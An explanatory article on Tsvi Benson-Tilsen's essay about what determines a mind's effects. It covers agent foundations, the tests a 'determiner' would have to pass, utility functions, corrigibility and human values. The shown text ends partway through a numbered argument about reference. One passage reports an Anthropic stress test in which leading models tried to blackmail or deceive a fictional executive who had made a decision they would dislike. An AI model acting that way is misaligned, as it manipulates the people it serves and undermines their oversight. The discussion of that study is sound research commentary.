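# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's question "What determines a mind's effects?"

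## What the question asks

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI from destroying humanity. According to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page, he joined in June 2017 and worked on the foundations of rational agency. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he decided he was not smart enough to solve the problem of AI safety, and that he doubts anyone now living is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which argues for editing the genes of human embryos, partly in the hope that more intelligent people will solve it.

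Benson-Tilsen's field at MIRI is called agent foundations. Its researchers use philosophy and mathematics to make notions such as agency, decision and concept precise, because they think that plans for aligning a superintelligence (giving it aims that are good for people) may need precise versions of them. *Theory*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, defines the field in roughly this way. The post *We are confused about agency* (2026) says the programme developed around MIRI.

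Benson-Tilsen completed his essay "What determines a mind's effects?" on 9 April 2023. He published it on his own blog and, under his username, tsvibt (2023), on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where researchers discuss the risks of AI. He claims that someone has to answer the title's question before people can create minds that have large effects chosen by their creators.

Benson-Tilsen calls the question slippery. People who try to answer it tend to answer an easier question that sounds similar, often without noticing. The question can seem tautological or too crude to be worth asking. He grants that such impressions are usually partly right, but denies that they show the question has no substance. In a typical failure he describes, someone senses an unknown that involves three concrete things, A, B and C. They analyse A and B in detail, learn something real, and declare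 the whole matter solved, even though they haven't examined C and the original unknown is no clearer.

His remedy is to ask the question repeatedly in different words. When a LessWrong reader compared the essay to work with koans, the paradoxical questions that Zen students meditate on, Benson-Tilsen (2023) replied that it was consciously meditative and that he calls the practice "redescription". It involves describing a thing repeatedly while stressing different aspects, keeping different examples in mind, and sometimes banning a word one has relied on. So in the essay he takes the question's words one at a time ("effects", "mind", "determines", "a", "what") and looks for things each word covers that he does not mean.

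Rewording a question can sharpen it but cannot show that it is well posed, and each new wording risks changing it into a related but different question. Benson-Tilsen seems to know this. In a 2026 comment on *We are confused about agency*, he wrote that he had probably misstated the question, though he still considered it "more or less totally unaddressed".

### Effects

Benson-Tilsen defines the effects of a mind M as all the differences between the world with M and the world as it would have been without M. This very broad definition includes accidents and by-products, such as waste heat from M's computers, as well as anything M was trying to do, such as its inventions. He narrows it in two ways.

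Benson-Tilsen wants to know what sort of changes a mind makes to the world, so he asks about the direction of its effects. The size of those effects depends on how strong the mind is. Two minds might both push the world towards more forest, one by planting a hillside and the other by replanting a continent. They differ in capability but push in the same direction, so he sets capability aside from the start.

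Benson-Tilsen warns that "direction" is only a metaphor. It suggests that a mind's effects have a compact description, which they may not. He uses the plural, "directions", to weaken that suggestion. The metaphor also calls for caution because a stronger mind both pushes harder and discovers options that a weaker one could not have conceived, and it need not use those options to go further in the same direction.

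Benson-Tilsen also narrows the question to a mind's ultimate effects, those it finally brings about: "What determines the directions of a mind's ultimate effects on the cosmos?" Minds do many things only as steps towards something else, and they may undo those things afterwards. A builder, for example, puts up scaffolding and later takes it down, so the scaffolding is a misleading guide to the builder's direction.

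A commenter was suspicious of the terms "reversible" and "final" effects. The commenter argued that no effect is reversible on the block-universe view of time, because past, present and future all exist equally and nothing that happens ever goes away. There may also be no final effects, because rising entropy may eventually erase everything a mind has done. The commenter suggested speaking instead of a first-order approximation to the effects, meaning roughly their main tendency across space and time.

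Benson-Tilsen replied that "reversible" refers to whatever order of determination is relevant, meaning the order in which one thing determines another, and not necessarily to physical time. His example was acausal trade, in which agents with no causal contact each act on a prediction of what the other would do. He did not want a definition that excluded such trade. He conceded that the word needs more explanation, but thought people should trust the obvious intuition behind it until someone proves otherwise.

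The point about the block universe is weak even without this reply. A block universe can still contain scaffolding on Monday and none on Friday, and undoing requires no more than that. The point about entropy is harder, and the reply does not address it. If the universe ends in the same uniform state whatever any mind does, then "ultimate" cannot mean "last", because all minds would have the same last effects. Benson-Tilsen hints at another sense when he says that the effects of subgoals are subordinate to the goals they serve. Perhaps the ultimate effects are the ones that a mind brings about for their own sake. That reading works however the universe ends, but it defines ultimate effects in terms of goals, and Benson-Tilsen means to leave open whether goals determine a mind's effects. The commenter's approximation avoids both problems only because it is vague about what it approximates.

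### Minds

The word "mind" reflects Benson-Tilsen's guess that things with large effects on the world will turn out to be integrated. He expects their parts to pass information in internal languages, correct errors and generally become coherent. He tries to do without the word because he would rather not build this guess into the question.

"Thing that has large effects" is too broad, since it includes the whole cosmos. Everything that happens, happens because the cosmos is the way it is. "Thing that has especially large effects given its size" excludes the cosmos but includes a powerful bomb, which is plainly off the topic. Raising the threshold does not help, because one can imagine a far more powerful bomb, or a device that triggers vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. One could also restrict the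 question to the kinds of powerful thing that people are likely to meet. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is a reasonable question, but the things it covers have little in common. His list includes nations, artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with the full range of human mental abilities), superviruses and vacuum-collapse bombs.

Benson-Tilsen separates two questions about any kind of thing X. The first is how likely it is that, when we meet a small thing with very large effects, it will be an X. The second is what determines the effects of an X. The second doesn't depend on the answer to the first, so someone who expects the next great upheaval to come from a virus can reject his forecast about minds and still work on what determines a mind's effects.

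Replacing X with "mind" brings back the earlier ambiguity. The word might carry definite assumptions, for example that minds are integrated, reason with probabilities, or search through possible plans. It could also be defined by pointing to an example. Benson-Tilsen considers pointing at wherever AI research is heading, but settles on pointing at humanity. A mind is then, roughly, whatever lets humans reshape the face of the Earth, or a stronger version of it. His question now concerns anything that changes the world greatly and does so in the way humanity has. Under this definition, "minds search" is an extra claim about how humanity changes the world, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it.

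This deals with the bomb, which does not work by that route. It also deals with the opposite case, the thermostat, which Benson-Tilsen discusses in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room but has no large effects on the world, and he thinks one can say it has values only by stretching the term.

Pointing, however, gives no way to recognise a mind from the inside, and what it points at is not obviously a single mind. Millions of humans reshaped the Earth over many generations, with the help of writing, markets and states. If the route includes all of that, a civilisation may be a better example of what Benson-Tilsen is after than a person is, and nations, which he listed among the miscellany, may fit the definition.

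### Natural minds that grow

A designer needs only one mind that works, so Benson-Tilsen first tries a version of the question that asks for any mind that someone can manufacture and whose effects they can specify from outside. He then widens the question to minds in general because he thinks a designer would need that broader understanding first, though this is contested.

Benson-Tilsen restricts the question to natural minds. These are minds that are likely to exist or easy to design, that have the properties minds have by default, and whose properties do not pull strongly against each other. He excludes minds "balanced on a razor's edge". Someone could perhaps contrive a mind whose effects all depend on one conspicuous switch, but studying it would teach us little about the minds that people will probably build. Natural minds may not form a single class. In *Are there cognitive realms?*,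 Benson-Tilsen (2022) had already asked whether there are open-ended ways of thinking that differ radically from each other, though he admitted that he had no clear examples. If there are, the question may need a different answer for each.

Benson-Tilsen is also asking about minds that grow. *The voyage of novelty*, from January 2023, argues that people want AGI in order to understand things they do not yet understand. He uses "novelty" for understanding that is new to a mind and does not translate readily into what the mind already has. People cannot install by hand an understanding they lack, so he thinks the best way to make a creative mind is to build processes that can discover novelty unaided. His question is therefore about a mind that starts as a core, or seed, that people can feasibly build, and then grows mostly under its own power.

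Benson-Tilsen first wrote that if a mind were entirely autonomous, it would make no sense to ask what specifies its effects, because nobody outside it would be specifying them. He later marked this as an error. He now thinks that a mind can specify its own effects, and perhaps has to, since its concepts will change as it grows and it will have to choose how to care about things in terms of the new concepts.

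### The manufacturer answer

Benson-Tilsen compares the easy answer, that the people who build a mind determine its effects, to a shell game, the street trick in which the ball is never under the shell one looks at. His earlier *Shell games* (2022) develops the comparison using designs for perpetual motion such as Bhāskara's wheel, which has weights that swing outwards on one side and supposedly keep it turning. If asked what lifts the weights on the rising side, the inventor points to the weights on the falling side. If asked why those pull harder, he replies that they sit further from the centre. If asked what moved them there, he credits some other part. Each reply sounds plausible, but none of the parts he names can keep the wheel turning.

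The manufacturer answer follows the same pattern. Its defender first says that the manufacturer settles the mind's effects by designing and governing every detail of it, at every level. But such a mind has no creativity, and Benson-Tilsen judges it "probably nearly useless", since the point of making a mind is to use its understanding and planning. When asked where the useful new understanding comes from, the defender says that the mind finds it by itself. In that case the manufacturer does not govern every detail, and nobody has explained what ties the new understanding to the intended effects.

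In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) argues that when a mind grows past what humans do, its new ideas invalidate outsiders' predictions and specifications of its effects. A maker writes the specification using the concepts available at the time, but the mind later acts on concepts that the specification does not mention. Mother Jones quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on existing systems. He wrote in April 2025 that developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms and so cannot meaningfully predict certain dangerous behaviours or easily rule them out. The magazine also describes a stress test in which Anthropic gave leading models a fictional executive whose decision they would dislike. Five of them tried to blackmail or trick the executive in more than 75 percent of simulations. The scenario was extreme and artificial, so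 the result is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use, but it is fair evidence that developers can make a system without choosing how it behaves.

Benson-Tilsen's own example exposes a gap in the argument. AlphaZero is a program that plays chess and similar games. Nobody understands exactly why it makes a given move, as he notes in *The voyage of novelty*, yet people can handle it safely because it only plays a narrow kind of game. It is very good at what it does although its makers did not control it in every detail, and its effects stay within bounds they chose. So a maker has an option besides total control and unexplained autonomy, which is to let a mind work freely within a limited domain. Benson-Tilsen answers that science has no such limits, because scientists keep reconfiguring their own thinking to describe an ever wider range of phenomena. That seems right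 about science as a whole. But "nearly useless" is still too strong as a general verdict, and the force of the argument depends on how much of the work people want from AI can be divided into limited tasks. *Shell games* itself suggests that a visibly safe search program that is not an agent could perhaps find the crucial understanding in an inert form. Benson-Tilsen regards this as an open question and would count success as a large advance.

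A manufacturer's control might also be spread over design, training and later supervision rather than sit in one place. In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen allows that a sound scheme might have no fixed answer to his questions, just as the beams that carry a building's load can change with where people put the furniture. A reviewer on LessWrong added that "a cute analogy by itself proves little" and that any particular proposal may be free of the flaw it suggests. The reviewer also remarked that a deep theoretical principle can refute a huge range of designs at once. The analogy with perpetual motion fails here, because a physicist can use conservation of energy to dismiss Bhāskara's wheel without finding the faulty part, but nobody has proved a comparable law about minds. Benson-Tilsen therefore cannot dismiss every manufacturer in advance, but he can ask each of them to answer his question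 by naming what in the seed will still determine the mind's effects after the mind has outgrown its makers' understanding.

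## What would count as an answer

To say what determines a mind's effects, one must first settle what "determines" means. Benson-Tilsen starts with four answers that are hard to deny but don't help anyone make a mind with chosen effects. They are that all of a mind's parts and surroundings determine its effects, that the effects determine themselves, that anything in the mind determines them, and that the whole mind does. His reasons for rejecting these answers lead to the tests a better answer would have to pass.

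### All the parts and surroundings

A mind's building blocks, such as neurons or transistors, cause everything it does, together with the environment that supplies its data and tasks. Benson-Tilsen accepts this and considers whether the answer might be the smallest set of causes that suffices. But if nearly everything in a mind affects everything else, that set may be the whole mind and its world. Even a shorter list of neurons wouldn't show what those neurons were doing, how they worked with the rest of the mind, or what would happen if someone altered them.

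He thinks such explanations are true but at the wrong level of description. Suppose someone asks a person why they moved their hand in a certain way. The asker wants to hear something like "I was trying to make a snapping noise", not a record of which neurons fired and when. The record wouldn't be the answer even though a superintelligent asker could work the answer out from it.

His other example is addition in a computer. An engineer asked to point to "the addition" might start with the arithmetic logic unit, the circuit that adds numbers of ordinary size. But very large numbers also involve the memory, long lists of numbers may involve the graphics processor, and the program's code always plays a part. The computer does add, but the addition has no fixed location in it. An engineer who gives up and points to the whole computer has still missed the point of the request.

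Perfect physical knowledge does not supply the missing concept either. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Koan divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*, points out that someone could simulate a calculator's physics accurately enough to predict its every response without understanding addition as a concept, apart from what they needed to program the simulator. *Time is homogeneous sequentially composable determination*, an essay he refers readers to, treats the result of an addition as "prior to" the lights on the calculator's screen. The screen shows 5 because two and three make five, and the electrons are how it comes to show 5. The essay lists other ways one thing can determine another without being its physical cause: premises determine a conclusion, a goal determines its subgoals, and the broad plan of a building determines its details.

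Benson-Tilsen therefore replaces causes with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. An element of a mind passes the counterfactual test if changing it would have changed the mind's effects. It need not be a physical part. For example, one might ask what would happen if the mind let the specifier veto its actions, or if it tried to manufacture a strawberry.

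He concedes that this kind of counterfactual needs more explanation. A mind could come to want a strawberry through many different physical changes, each with its own side effects, so the test gives no definite result until someone specifies what else to hold fixed. The test also admits new candidates without excluding old ones such as neurons, since changing the neurons changes what the mind does.

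### The effects themselves

"A mind's effects determine its effects" would be a sufficient answer, though it sounds empty, if a specifier could run the mind, observe and judge all its effects, adjust it, and repeat until the effects were the ones they wanted. They would not need to know why the final version worked, because they would have seen it work in every case.

Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody can check every case even for quite simple programs, such as one that sorts lists. As an illustration (not his), a list of 20 distinct items can start in 20 × 19 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would take about 77 years to check them all, and about 1,600 years if the list had one more item.

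A proof from the program's structure covers every starting order at once. For example, a program might keep the front of the list sorted and insert each new item in its proper place there. The front starts as a single item, so it is in order. If it is in order before an insertion, it is in order afterwards. So once the program has inserted the last item, the whole list is in order, whatever its length or starting order.

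The same approach works for programs in practical use. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved that about 900 lines of Java code sort correctly for all possible inputs, assuming that the computer does not run out of memory. The proof took about four person-months and a million steps, most of them automatic. They found that the original version would never finish if a list contained the same single value many times. Tests on random lists would rarely have included such a case. Long use doesn't guarantee that a program is correct either. TimSort is the default sorting program in Java, Android and Python, and runs on billions of devices, but de Gouw and de Boer could not prove it correct because it had a bug.

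For these proofs, Beckert and colleagues could write down what they wanted in eight lines, which mainly require the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. Nobody has a comparable statement of the effects they want from a powerful mind. A specifier who runs a mind and adjusts it may also observe its ultimate effects too late to change them, which isn't a problem when a program only sorts lists.

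### The person doing the specifying

Whether someone needs an answer thus depends on how much they can check. Benson-Tilsen therefore adds an external specifier to the question, meaning anyone outside the mind who tries to settle what effects it will have. He then asks, "How can we, ourselves, specify a mind's effects?"

Benson-Tilsen thinks the question in that form depends less on who asks it than it seems to. Someone who wants a mind to spread forests and someone who wants it to spread deserts both have to find the relevant structure in the mind, understand it and learn how to change it. Almost any specifier would need much the same knowledge, whatever effects they wanted. But he adds that some effects are harder to specify than others, and that there may be several quite different ways to specify them. One specifier might alter the training data, another might alter the odds of getting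 one kind of mind rather than another, and others might adjust the mind's machinery or add to it. Each might need to understand different things.

Benson-Tilsen deals with the dependence by splitting the question into what within a mind can specify its effects and how an external specifier can use it. This only partly succeeds, because although how much an element settles and how large it is are facts about the mind, whether a specifier can understand and set the element also depends on the specifier. His superintelligent asker, who can read a person's intention from a record of their neurons, could perhaps use elements that a human could not.

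### Anything in the mind, or all of it

If everything in a mind slightly influences everything else, then anything in it passes the counterfactual test. Suppose a mind that aims to plant forests learns a stray fact about soil, and so plants oaks instead of pines. The fact changed the mind's effects, but it isn't why the mind plants forests.

Benson-Tilsen therefore asks for a determiner that is comprehensive, meaning that it "screens off" the details of the rest of the mind from the mind's ultimate effects. The term comes from probability theory and means here that someone who already knows the determiner learns nothing more about the effects from the other details, or in symbols, P(effects | determiner, details) = P(effects | determiner).

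In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a simple program that plays perfect chess. It searches a vast number of possibilities, but an observer can tell, without following the search, that it will win from any winning position. The former world champion Garry Kasparov is a less clear-cut case because he keeps revising his view of a position as new ideas occur to him. An observer cannot foresee his moves, but can still guess that he will win.

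A determiner has to do more to be comprehensive in a mind that acts on the whole world. Benson-Tilsen expects it to direct the mind's abilities towards one set of effects and away from conflicting ones, and to stay in place when the mind revises itself. Other elements of the mind must not be able to override it or wear it down. He thinks a built-in rule requiring particular actions would usually fail, because a deeper organising force in the mind would tend to get around it.

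Benson-Tilsen adds that a determiner should be dense, meaning that it is small compared with the mind yet determines most of its effects. Otherwise the whole mind would qualify, since someone who knew everything about it would have no further details to learn. That answer would give a specifier nothing in particular to set. Density is a matter of degree, and he does not say how much is enough.

### An element that people can use

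Small elements can still be useless to a specifier. For example, a program might generate a simulated world from a random seed, a number of perhaps twenty digits. Given the program, the seed determines everything that happens in the simulation. Yet someone who wants a peaceful world cannot work out which seed to choose, and can only try one after another.

Benson-Tilsen settles on "wieldy" rather than "small" to describe the kind of determiner he wants. A specifier can set a wieldy determiner in terms close to what they care about. The determiner may be hard to understand at first, and the specifier may have to learn new ideas to use it, but they must be able to learn its language or translate it into their own.

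He also suggests that a determiner should be "in kind", meaning that specifiers should be able to use their own way of deciding between effects. Suppose someone cares about both wilderness and housing but has not worked out how to weigh them. If the mind had only a dial for the amount of forest, they would have to work that out before setting the dial. An in-kind determiner would let them pass on both concerns, including the trade-off they are still struggling with.

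Benson-Tilsen lists neurons, weights, transistors, probability distributions and control systems as things that probably can't be determiners, because they aren't the sort of thing people care about. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts in an artificial neural network. People care about things like whether their children are safe and what sort of person they are becoming.

His 2024 dialogue adds a practical reason. In it, someone can watch a computer's memory and has to work out that the program is using a hash table, which stores each item at a location the program calculates. The table may occupy a different part of the memory on each run, with its contents scattered differently. An expert on hash tables might sometimes recognise one, but a person who lacked the concept would not know what to look for. One speaker argues that science should work on brains as it does on anything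 else. The other concedes that it would "in the very long run", though mostly as a side effect.

Weights pass the counterfactual test, since developers change what a system does by changing its weights. The objection to them is that they are not small as a whole, and a single weight means nothing to the person setting it. But whatever determines an artificial mind's effects may well consist physically of some pattern in its weights, much as addition in a calculator consists of moving electrons. A researcher who found such a pattern and could say in ordinary terms what it made the mind do would have met the objection.

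Benson-Tilsen's remaining test is that a determiner should be knowable, meaning that the specifier can know that it determines the mind's effects, even without knowing what those effects will be. *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) gives the example of a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from axioms. People can know that its conclusions will follow from the axioms without knowing what the conclusions are.

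A determiner can be knowable without being wieldy, as when an agent's goal is encrypted. Suppose an idealised agent acts on a utility function, which gives each possible world a number, and tries to make that number as high as it can. Observers may be able to see from the agent's structure that it will bring about whatever world has the highest number. But if the function is in a code that only the agent can read, they cannot tell which world that is or write in a different one. Benson-Tilsen raises this case and leaves open whether such a function should count.

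A determiner can also be wieldy without being knowable. Suppose a mind will always follow one plain sentence that its maker typed in and can easily change. If the maker cannot tell this mind from one that will drop the sentence after growing stronger, they do not know that the sentence determines what the mind does.

### What kinds of thing might qualify

Benson-Tilsen tries not to assume that a determiner is an object, such as a box containing a utility function or a homunculus, a little person in the head who makes the decisions. A determiner might instead be a criterion by which the mind acts, a virtue it holds to, or a tendency that reinforces itself. A mind might also work like a parliament, where the rules of debate could matter more than any one member.

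He also suggests that control might pass continually from one part of the mind to another. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that a comprehensive determiner stay fixed, since no single part would keep control. The suggestion works only if something about the handovers stays the same, such as a rule for choosing the next part.

He also writes that there "may be no answers", because some minds may have no elements that densely determine their effects, so that nothing much smaller than the whole mind would determine them. A critic later argued for this possibility by comparing minds with embryos and ecosystems. Benson-Tilsen's grounds for hope are that everyday ideas of values and intentions, and research in decision theory, seem to reflect an intuition that dense determiners are feasible or natural. That intuition explains why people look for them, but it is little evidence that they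 exist. Five months later, in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) wrote that people do not know what sort of element determines a mind's effects, "certainly not well enough to specify those effects".

### The final question

The essay ends with one long question, which Benson-Tilsen calls a "central instantiation" of the fundamental question, so he leaves room for others. It runs as follows, phrase by phrase:

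- "What sort of element can" asks for a kind of thing. Benson-Tilsen thinks people need some idea of the kind before they can look for a particular element in a particular mind.
- "knowably, wieldily-to-human-caring, densely" gives three of the tests, and makes it explicit that the specifier is human.
- "make available for exogenous comprehensive specification" takes the place of "determine". "Exogenous" means from outside the mind. The word "counterfactual" has gone, but the idea remains, because nobody can specify effects by setting an element unless a different setting would lead to different effects.
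- "the directions of the ultimate effects on the cosmos" leaves out the size of the effects, and also any steps that the mind may later undo.
- "had by a natural, autonomously-growing" excludes freakish contrivances, along with minds that a manufacturer governs in every detail.
- "entity which we will encounter that has large effects" stands in for "mind", and confines the question to things that people will actually have to deal with.
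- "by the same route that humanity reshapes the Earth" excludes bombs and viruses.

The demands for autonomous growth and for specification from outside are in tension. A mind can meet both only if a specifier can fix the direction of its effects while leaving open most of what it will learn and how it will think.

Within two months, Benson-Tilsen had found fault with his wording. In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, he writes that he had been asking for a rudder, a part that an outsider can turn to steer the mind. Talking about putting a goal into an agent suggests that the agent already has a slot for one. He decided he should also have asked what has to be in place for an element to determine a mind's effects at all. He writes that a goal that nothing in the mind reads or acts on is "just an inscription on a box", so a full answer would have to describe what in the rest of the mind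 makes it a goal.

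## Whether goals or values could be the answer

People usually explain what someone did by naming a goal, so goals are the obvious candidates for a determiner. Benson-Tilsen examines them in the June 2023 essay in which he criticizes his earlier search for a rudder. There he coins "telopheme" (from Greek, roughly "goal-sayer") for the element that states a mind's ultimate effects, and "telophore" (roughly "goal-bearer") for the smallest set of other elements that makes the telopheme work as a goal. He points out that the term "telopheme" carries a hidden assumption that ultimate effects are "speakable" at all.

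### The utility function as a candidate

Benson-Tilsen's example of a telopheme is the utility function of an idealised agent. The agent is omnipotent, so it can bring about whichever possible world its function scores highest. It is "Cartesian", meaning that its mind is separate from the world it acts on. He thinks such a function "perhaps" determines the world densely, knowably and wieldily.

The function is dense if it is short compared with everything the agent does because of it. A function that counts trees might take one line but lead an agent to cover a planet with trees, which takes countless actions. But Benson-Tilsen says only that we can imagine a compact function, and most functions are not compact. One with no pattern would need a separate entry for every possible world. Density therefore depends on what the specifier wants, and nobody has shown that what humans want has a short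 description.

Knowability is the easiest test, since even an agent with an encrypted function might pass it. Wieldiness is harder. Someone with access to the agent could change its course by writing a new function that gives the highest score to the world they want, but only if our language about possible worlds can be faithfully translated into the agent's. Benson-Tilsen calls this condition a "big if".

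Suppose a specifier wants forests, but the agent describes worlds as arrangements of particles. The specifier has to say which arrangements are forests. If their translation also covers plastic trees, the agent may fill the world with plastic while doing exactly what its function requires. *Human wanting* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) illustrates how this difficulty varies. A diamond is fairly well specified, because it is a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, though some ambiguity remains and would matter if a powerful agent started making diamonds. A paperclip raises more questions, such as how big it must be and whether someone has to clip paper with it. "Thriving civilisation" is very ambiguous, so the translation is hardest for the sort of thing a specifier is likely to care about most.

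### What makes it a goal

The effect of a utility function depends on the rest of the agent, as a small example, which is not Benson-Tilsen's, shows. Suppose that only three worlds are possible, A, B and C, and that one route leads to each. The function scores them 5, 8 and 2, so the agent takes the route to B. A specifier who prefers C raises its score to 10, and the agent brings about C. But if the agent's world-model, the part that predicts where each route leads, mixes up the routes to A and C, the agent still scores C highest and tries to reach it, but takes the route to A and brings about A.

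Let U(w) be the score of world w, and let m(r) be the world that the agent expects route r to lead to. The agent takes the route with the highest U(m(r)). The specifier sets U, but the result also depends on m and on the search that compares the routes. If the agent stopped searching after looking at the routes to A and B, it would bring about B, even with a perfect world-model and a score of 10 for C. So the same scores can lead to any of the three worlds. U screens off the rest of the agent only if the rest works properly, and the telophore is whatever meets that condition.

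Benson-Tilsen rejects the idea that the telophore is everything in the agent except the utility function, because nobody could then know that the agent had a goal without knowing everything about the agent. He thinks all an outsider needs to know about the world-model is that it correctly predicts the consequences of the courses of action open to the agent. In the example, the outsider has to know that m matches each route to the right world, and can ignore the agent's other beliefs.

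An outsider might learn this from how the agent forms its beliefs. Benson-Tilsen imagines a Bayesian world-model, which spreads probability over a very wide range of hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predict observations well. Someone who knows the agent works this way can tell, without following each observation and update, that it will form correct beliefs about anything that leaves evidence. Benson-Tilsen makes an exception for "hypothetical demons", by which he seems to mean hypotheses that describe scheming agents. These might predict well until the mind trusts them and then mislead it.

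This argument makes the telophore smaller in the sense that an outsider needs to know less about the world-model, though the world-model itself is as large as ever. That is probably the sense that matters to a specifier. But the argument covers only what the agent will eventually believe. An agent that had one chance to choose a route, and no earlier evidence about where the routes led, would discover its mistake only on arriving at A. A specifier who cares about irreversible effects needs to know that the world-model will be accurate in time, which is much harder to infer from the agent's structure.

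The telophore has to include more than the agent's decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions, though less than the whole agent. Benson-Tilsen also considers the decision theory as a candidate because it seems to turn a goal into action, but he answers that it cannot turn a goal into effects without a world-model.

In one case it has to include something outside the agent. Suppose a human can modify a powerful mind in any way they like. AI safety researchers call a mind that accepts such correction "corrigible". If the mind has a telopheme, Benson-Tilsen argues, its telophore extends across both the mind and the human. Nothing inside the mind alone would explain why the human left the telopheme in place. In the three-world example, a supervisor who saw the agent setting out for C might lower C's score back to 2, and the world would end up as B. An observer would have to know what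 the supervisor will tolerate to predict which world will come about.

*Human wanting* suggests that this arrangement is hard to avoid in an AI meant to serve people. Humans are right to treat what they want as provisional and open to revision. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the AI must be correctable in every respect, since every aspect of it bears on what the human and the AI together want. He would even let the human make a correction that ruined the AI's correctability, as long as the AI gave a warning first. A designer who follows this advice gives up on finding a complete determiner inside the AI, because a person partly determines its effects.

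### Wanting without a fixed goal

People are not much like the idealised agent. Benson-Tilsen writes in the telopheme essay that humans do not have a telopheme, "at least not yet", and that other minds we meet may not have one at first. But he suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore, because minds that keep creating new understanding tend to become more coherent. He compares having a telophore without a telopheme to having the drive to protect one's children before having any. The drive exists in some sense, but it becomes the pursuit of a goal only when there is a particular child to protect. This comparison fits poorly with his own definition of a telophore as whatever makes a telopheme work.

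*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026), a post that links to his essay, describes an agent with a "goal-shaped hole", which can pursue many goals but needs someone or something to supply one. It also describes a goal that has no machinery of its own and depends on an agent to pursue it, much as a virus depends on a cell to reproduce. The post suggests that the goals in a human mind may be of this kind, moving in and out of a slot that the mind uses for planning. If so, the goal currently in the slot explains what a person is doing now, but the person's ultimate effects depend more on whatever decides which goal comes next.

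People normally use the word "values" for something more lasting than the goal of the moment. But *Human wanting* describes how much else the everyday idea of valuing or wanting something includes. If a person deeply wants X, then X has a good chance of happening unless it is difficult or requires large sacrifices. The person uses new knowledge and skills to bring X about, not to destroy the chance of it. They interpret X sensibly and don't pursue it so extremely that it stops being good. They also want all this to remain true as they change, and they notice when it starts to fail and correct it. People can also sometimes choose what to want.

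A mind that wanted things in this way would come close to passing Benson-Tilsen's tests. But he calls it "dubious" that human wanting has all these features, and more dubious still that the wanting of other minds does. Human wants vary too much for one description to fit them all. Some are stable while others fade, some contradict each other, and some concern how a person thinks rather than any state of the world. He also warns against inferring all these features from behaviour. If another mind acts as though it wants something, the conclusions we would draw about a human may not follow.

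### The promissory idea of values

In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen keeps the everyday idea of wanting despite its unreliability, and doesn't replace it with a strict definition. He starts with the requirement that people should be able to use a mind's values, whatever they are, to specify the direction of the mind's ultimate effects. He treats this as a test of both minds and the concept of values. If nobody can say clearly what it would mean for a mind to meet the requirement, the concept needs more work.

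He therefore calls the idea of values "promissory". Someone who uses it now is betting that it is a good starting point and that revising it will eventually produce concepts that do let people specify a mind's effects. He distinguishes a concept, which is how people understand something at present, from an idea, which also includes the concept's history and the concepts that will later replace it. A strict definition would be easier to analyse, but he fears it would stop the idea from developing.

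Benson-Tilsen's conjecture is about the concept of values that people already have, so it could turn out to be wrong. Defining values as whatever determines a mind's effects would make the conjecture true by definition, but nobody would learn anything about minds from it. It is still hard to tell whether the conjecture is wrong. If the present concept fails, the conjecture may be wrong, or the concept may only need another revision. Someone who always chose the second explanation could defend the conjecture indefinitely.

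### Values that run through the mind

*Ah Motiva 2* also gives a specific reason to doubt that values could serve as a rudder. Benson-Tilsen asks whether values are essentially "diasystemic", a word he introduced in *Endo dia para and ecto systemic novelty* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023). He calls new understanding diasystemic if it consists of many small shifts throughout the mind, like a change in a language's grammar, and endosystemic if it fits into the mind as one more part, like a new word. In programming, the contrast is between rewriting the whole program in a different style and adding a function.

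Benson-Tilsen's main example of a diasystemic value is a friendship. Someone notices a friend in the street more readily than a faint acquaintance, and if the two have been drifting apart, noticing the friend can revive the friendship. A person who takes up an activity that is better with the friend develops skills that depend on the friend, as a chef's skills depend on tools being in their usual places. These habits of attention, memories and skills support one another, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that together they make up the friendship. He asks what would be left if someone deleted all the "mere models" related to the friend. The person might feel warmth on seeing the friend, but it could soon fade with nothing to draw them back into the old patterns.

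The thought experiment shows that the friendship needs these models, but not quite that it consists of them, since a thing can depend on something that isn't part of it, as a fire depends on air. Still, the example makes it hard to believe that a human value is one piece of brain tissue or one concept, and Benson-Tilsen regards the modest claim that it is neither as "visibly true".

He adds that the condition is partly temporary. A person could write down that someone is a good friend and keep the message somewhere they trust. The message alone might then be enough to state the value, and would determine it somewhat more densely than the natural tangle does. But the message would still need a telophore, because the person would have to trust it and act on it.

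A value that runs through a mind may still have a short description. Benson-Tilsen compares endosystemic novelty to movement along one axis, and diasystemic novelty to movement in a direction that has a component along many axes. In a space with a thousand axes, a step in the direction that has an equal component along each changes all thousand coordinates. But if we redraw the axes so that one of them points in that direction, we can describe the step with a single number. If values are like this, a specifier who found the right way to describe the mind could still find them dense. Minds may not be so orderly, though, and finding the right description could be most of the work.

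### The argument from reference

Benson-Tilsen raises the objection that perhaps human values are tangled up with human abilities only because evolution made humans, and that a better-designed mind would keep the two apart. He answers "Maybe!" and then offers an argument that might apply to any mind.

Benson-Tilsen starts with the example of picking up some blueberries, and asks where in him the value is. The circuits that control his hands depend on the shape of his hands, and would differ if he had very small hands or extra fingers. His visual cortex has learned to bring blueberries to his attention, and his spatial memory keeps track of the nearest ones. He argues that he has to know what blueberries are to like them, and has to interact with them to know what they are. Hands, or something else that plays their part, therefore help make it true that he values blueberries. This is his reply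 to the objection that the hand circuits, visual cortex and spatial memory are only tools of some deeper circuit that does the valuing.

He generalises this into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind can value a thing only if it can refer to it.
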